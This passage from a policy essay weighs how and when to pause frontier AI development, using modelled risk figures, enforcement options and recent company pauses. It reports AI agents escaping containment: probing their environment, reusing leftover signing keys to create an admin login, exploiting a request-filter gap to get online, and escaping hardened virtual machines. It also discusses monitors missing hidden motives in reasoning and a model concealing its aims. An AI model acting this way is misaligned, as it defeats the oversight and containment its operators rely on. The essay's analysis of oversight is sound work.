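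This has to happen very quickly. If a takeoff takes a week, a delay of a few days might let the cheat complete it, or at least copy its models and methods to somewhere safe. The cheat could also use millions of AI agents to look for weaknesses in the inspection system, and send troops to defend its data centres. A third power makes the arrangement harder. If China could reach some of Europe's data centres and the United States could reach others, the United States would have to trust China to destroy the ones within China's reach.

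Forethought's greatest doubt is whether a country would carry out its threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. The fear of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other would here discourage the victim of cheating from acting. If China destroyed America's data centres, it would expect to lose its own. To prevent rapid rebuilding, each country would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

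Mutual destruction would also leave China weaker relative to the United States. In Plan A, China has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040. After mutual destruction, each country would have only the chips it had kept in protected storage, and China would have a tenth as many.

A government would accept these losses only if it was still convinced that a fast takeoff could end in an AI takeover. Leaders change, and a government that debated for several days might act too late. Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to attack without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of both economies. It would also let AI decide whether to attack, even though the countries don't trust AI development.

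### Resuming gradually

Developers could also use up the overhang slowly. After a year's pause, a regulator could limit capability research to one eighth of compute instead of letting it return to half. Gan acknowledges that a company held to a fixed share could regain its speed by buying more chips, so a limit on the amount of compute would be safer. Nobody would have to destroy or disable existing chips, because they could still be used to serve customers or do safety research.

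The limit delays top-expert-dominating AI until month 30, instead of month 23 if the company goes back to using half its compute. This delay could hurt a country that has paused alone. A year after the pause began, the old schedule is only half as fast as the company could go with its usual share of compute. By Gan's equations, a competitor whose own research was more than half as fast as the leader's would overtake it.

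Two countries that have paused together don't have that problem as long as both follow the rules. If they raised the permitted level of capability faster than chips and methods improved, they would narrow the gap between what they may build and what their chips could produce, which would leave less to gain from cheating. If they raised it more slowly, the overhang would keep growing. The limit would also have to hold until the end of the takeoff period. If the agreement collapsed before then, both countries could put all their remaining chips into a race.

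## Whether a halt can take effect in time

A pause can only start some time after it becomes desirable, and development continues in the meantime. Somebody first has to notice that AI systems are doing much of the research, and enough people have to agree that this is happening. A company or a government then has to decide to stop, and staff have to shut the work down.

The same delay in halting development allows a larger rise in capability when progress is accelerating. In Gan's scenario, which starts when AI fully automates software engineering, capability rises about halfway to its final level in 15 months and the rest of the way in three more. A three-month delay at the start allows 4 percent of the total rise, while a delay from month 12 to month 15 allows 20 percent.

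The table shows how a three-month delay affects the 12-month safety pause in that scenario. The figures for months 9 and 14 are estimates based on Gan's formulas.

| Planned start | Risk if the pause starts on time | Risk if it starts three months late |
|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 19% | 23% |
| Month 9 | 23% | 31% |
| Month 12 | 31% | 50% |
| Month 14 | 42% | 81% |

Without a pause, the risk is 75 percent. A pause planned for month 12 therefore loses more than 40 percent of its benefit by starting three months late. A pause planned for month 14 ends up worse than no pause, because the company spends the year operating a far more dangerous model.

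A regulator could allow for the delay by acting sooner, but would then have to act on weaker evidence. Suppose the available figures are three months old, and agreeing, deciding and stopping take another three months. To halt development at month 12, the regulator would have to begin at month 9 with figures from month 6, when capability has risen only 10 percent of the way. Few governments would stop a large industry on that evidence.

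Even short delays in halting become dangerous near the end of the takeoff period. One more week of development carries a risk of about 0.1 percent at the hazard Gan assumes for the start of the period, and about 24 percent at the final hazard.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders learn about research automation mostly from the companies doing it. Even METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which drew on internal data, left out most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted this evidence because it could help other developers accelerate too. That is a reasonable worry, but it leaves governments and competitors relying on METR's account of the most important evidence.

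That same month, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so anyone relying on the report would have had too low a figure for about three months. In Gan's scenario, a regulator with figures that old would believe at month 15 that capability had risen 29 percent of the way, when it had risen 49 percent.

Anthropic's February report had similar problems. METR found that it relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR's reviewers knew some of this material only because Anthropic had shared it with them for other projects. In its May review, METR objected that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and criticised its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR's own earlier research had shown that people answer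 such questions inaccurately.

Experts with good access can still disagree about how to interpret the numbers. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code as in 2024, and Kwa, who works at METR, tried to work out what this implied for the speed of research. If engineers used to spend half their time on other work, and each piece of code still needed the same amount of it, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise must therefore mean they now do less other work for each piece of code, perhaps because they test many more ideas and find good ones about as often as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

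Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research gives a rough idea of how long agreement can take. METR called it plausible that the company's models had met the threshold by mid-July, but most of the researchers involved doubted it. If the models had met it by then, nearly four months passed before the announcement on 10 November.

Checking that a pause is happening is easier than knowing when to start one. According to Gan, a regulator enforcing the simplest pause would have to observe that no compute is being used to train or improve models, while one enforcing a limit on monthly hazard would have to rely on outside assessors to estimate the hazard. A regulator could avoid much of the argument about when to start by tying the pause to something easy to observe, such as a date or the size of a training run. The pause might then start at the wrong time, but in Gan's scenario, starting a few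 months too early usually does much less harm than starting a few months too late.

### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI paused some of its research twice in 2026, which gives some evidence on how quickly a company can decide and act. The first pause followed its models' attack on Hugging Face in July.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents in one training run had increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. In a separate test, an internal model found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create an administrator login. OpenAI had this information but didn't recognise how serious it was, and its technical report concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

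OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (published 18 August 2026) describes the company's response to the attack. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then checked the remaining jobs one by one.

A second worry was Astra, a model still in development. Early evidence suggested it might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring.

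OpenAI continued some work throughout the pause. It ran smaller training runs and evaluations to study how its models behaved, and it prioritized moving safety and alignment jobs to the more secure systems. When it announced the pause, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra.

Engineers separated risky jobs more strictly from the internet and from one another. They also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tool-based evaluations of the most capable models. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference compute of the monitored work.

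The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the job. This removes much of the delay in agreeing to stop, since nobody has to prove first that the danger is real.

The monitoring can still miss things. Fortune (2026) cites research showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal its motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

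### OpenAI's pause in September

The new monitoring soon caught an escape, but the automatic stop failed. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training was doing a search task on a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. It found a gap in the system that filters requests for internet addresses and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot.

Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and two and a half hours passed before staff shut it down manually.

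OpenAI stopped the affected run first and then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reason, which was that the safety case for the run had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September, so it took at most five days to decide on it. It said work would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system against further attacks.

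The pause ended on 1 October, eleven days after the incident, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. The company decided not to resume training the escaped model. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a new run with better alignment training instead.

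OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack its own defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. It is reassuring that the company looked for these weaknesses, but the results show how much the earlier defences had missed.

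During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The goal is a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

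### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop a job. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing. The system can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room stops a job. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's ID. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again.

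Stopping the run took two and a half hours in September, so 35 seconds is a large improvement. However, the 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automated monitor has decided to stop the job. With up to 30 minutes for the alert and another 30 for staff to check it, a job could continue for an hour after the monitors first detected a problem, or for weeks if they detected nothing.

Both pauses also had a fairly clear purpose. OpenAI had security faults to fix, and it could test whether the repairs worked. If a company paused because research was going too fast, there would be no obvious repair after which it could resume. The two episodes show that a company can quickly stop its most advanced training and start again, but they provide little evidence about whether it could stay stopped for a year.

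### Stopping a whole industry

OpenAI's managers could stop its research because they controlled the jobs and the software that ran them. No equivalent of Control Room covers every developer. Even inside OpenAI, Control Room covers only research, and the company has separate procedures for shutting down services to customers.

Experts doubt that a simple switch could reliably shut down an advanced model. As Stan reports, large models run in data centres around the world that are designed to keep working when one part fails, and the developer may not control all of them. Other companies would also have to stop their own training, and somebody would have to check that they had.

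A government also needs the legal power to give the order. After the July attack, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy proposed a different bill that would leave control of the switch with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state officials on 18 September to work towards a kill switch for frontier models and to check regularly that it works.

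Companies could agree to a halt among themselves without waiting for a law, but competitors who agree to produce less can be breaking competition law, whatever their reasons. Amodei called for development to slow down so that safeguards could catch up, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the call. TechSpot reports that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

The AI Futures Project may still be right that the United States could order a basic pause almost immediately. A few companies do most of the frontier training, and the September pause shows that a company can comply within days. Most of the delay would probably come before the order, while officials argued about whether the situation justified it.

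Settling the conditions in advance could shorten that argument. OpenAI has proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't specify the threshold or what a developer must do to pass. Those questions would cause the most delay in an emergency, so the proposal will save little time until companies answer them.

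### Whether a later pause is harder to impose

Many people support a pause in principle but want to wait until AI is more advanced. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argues that they assume the world can stop exactly when it wants to. In practice, development would continue while people arranged the pause. The writer Michael Dickens adds that human-level AI would be so profitable that companies and their lobbyists would resist a pause much harder than they do now.

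The money at stake has grown. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of eightfold so far in 2026. At that latest rate, delaying a pause by three months would put about 1.7 times as much revenue at risk. The acceleration may not last, because it partly reflects Anthropic, which grows faster than OpenAI, becoming a larger share of the total.

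OpenAI paused valuable work in August, at what it described as great cost. But the pause applied to unreleased models, so OpenAI delayed future income without giving up existing sales. The pause also followed an actual attack. Anthropic kept going after announcing in November that it had met its own threshold. This fits Dickens' concern that a company will find it hard to accept the certain cost of pausing to avoid an uncertain disaster.

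Grace's point about timing is stronger for governments than for companies. Some people replied that the US government's controls on Fable, an Anthropic model, showed that it could act quickly. Those controls concerned access to the model, and a government can restrict access without stopping a company from developing the next one. The two bills introduced since July would go further, but Congress had passed neither by late September.

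Grace also argues that pausing once makes it easier to pause again, because people build the necessary systems and see that it can be done. OpenAI's experience supports this. The monitoring it expanded in August detected the September escape within minutes, and OpenAI later built a better way to stop jobs. If the company had waited for a more dangerous model before trying its first stop, it might have discovered only then that the automatic shutdown didn't work.

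Practice doesn't necessarily increase political support, though. Sceptics point to the Covid-19 pandemic, which gave governments experience of emergency measures but left many people more opposed to them. A pause on AI development would disrupt daily life far less than a lockdown, so the comparison is weak. Still, a badly designed early pause could discredit the idea of pausing, particularly if it let competitors catch up and had no visible effect on safety.

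Dickens also warns that enforcement will get harder. If AI can do most of the research, a small group with access to a good model could do the work of a large team of specialists, and inspectors would have less to look for. The group would still need chips for its experiments, which limits the danger for now. The argument gets stronger as methods improve and existing models spread.

### Waiting for visible danger

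The main political argument for waiting is that people will support a pause once they can see the danger. Dickens accepts that this could favour a later pause, especially if AI starts to take many jobs. Public anger might then outweigh the companies' financial interest in continuing.

Events since June partly confirm this. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill in the same month as the Hugging Face attack. By late September, a second senator's bill, California's order and a Senate investigation had followed, and the heads of two leading companies had publicly supported slowing down. So much activity in three months would probably not have happened without the incidents.

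But most of this support was for the power to shut down a dangerous system. A pause on development means stopping work on systems that have not yet caused any problems. Someone could easily favour an emergency switch and oppose a pause, and some companies might offer the switch instead of a pause.

The July attack was also a lucky warning, because the models were trying to complete cybersecurity tests and left evidence that investigators could follow. A model secretly pursuing its own aims would have reason to avoid detection until it could succeed. Even the July warning came after several weeks of smaller signs that OpenAI had failed to act on.

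A plan that relies on a frightening incident therefore works only if the incident is serious enough to change people's minds without doing irreversible damage, and the halt comes before the next incident. In Gan's scenario, about three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months, which leaves very little time between a convincing warning and the worst of the danger.

Visible danger can still make a pause possible, and advocates of an early pause would be wrong to ignore that. They could prepare the legal powers and inspection systems now, so that a government could act while public attention was high. This preparation would also help people who want to pause later, because a late pause has less room for delay.

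### Spending a limited lead

Another objection to an early pause is that it uses up a limited lead. If the United States is only four to eight months ahead of China, it might want to save that time for when it is most valuable.

OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 10 to 20 percent of the estimated American lead over China. But they applied only to some of OpenAI's work, and other American developers were free to continue. OpenAI may have lost ground to those developers without the country losing much of its lead. The company now argues that rules should apply to several developers at once, because one that holds back alone can fall behind.

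The objection has much less force against an agreement in which both countries stop. Gan compares the two kinds of pause in the model of competition between countries:

| Kind of pause | Worldwide risk, 18-month takeoff | Worldwide risk, 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leader alone, at its best start date | 29% | 49% |
| Both countries, 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both countries, 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

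In both cases, the leader can pause alone for at most about 12 months before the other country overtakes it. A joint pause can last longer, which gives safety researchers more time. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works, but the advantage of a joint pause is large.

The comparison also assumes that a pause takes effect as soon as the countries choose it. A real agreement would take much longer to arrange than a pause by one country. If both countries kept developing at full speed during the talks, they could lose much of the benefit of a pause before the agreement began. A short pause by the leading country could give the two countries more time to negotiate, but it would use up part of the lead, and the other country might prefer to keep talking while it caught up. The leader could reduce that risk by setting an end date for its pause and saying publicly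 that it would resume development if the talks failed.
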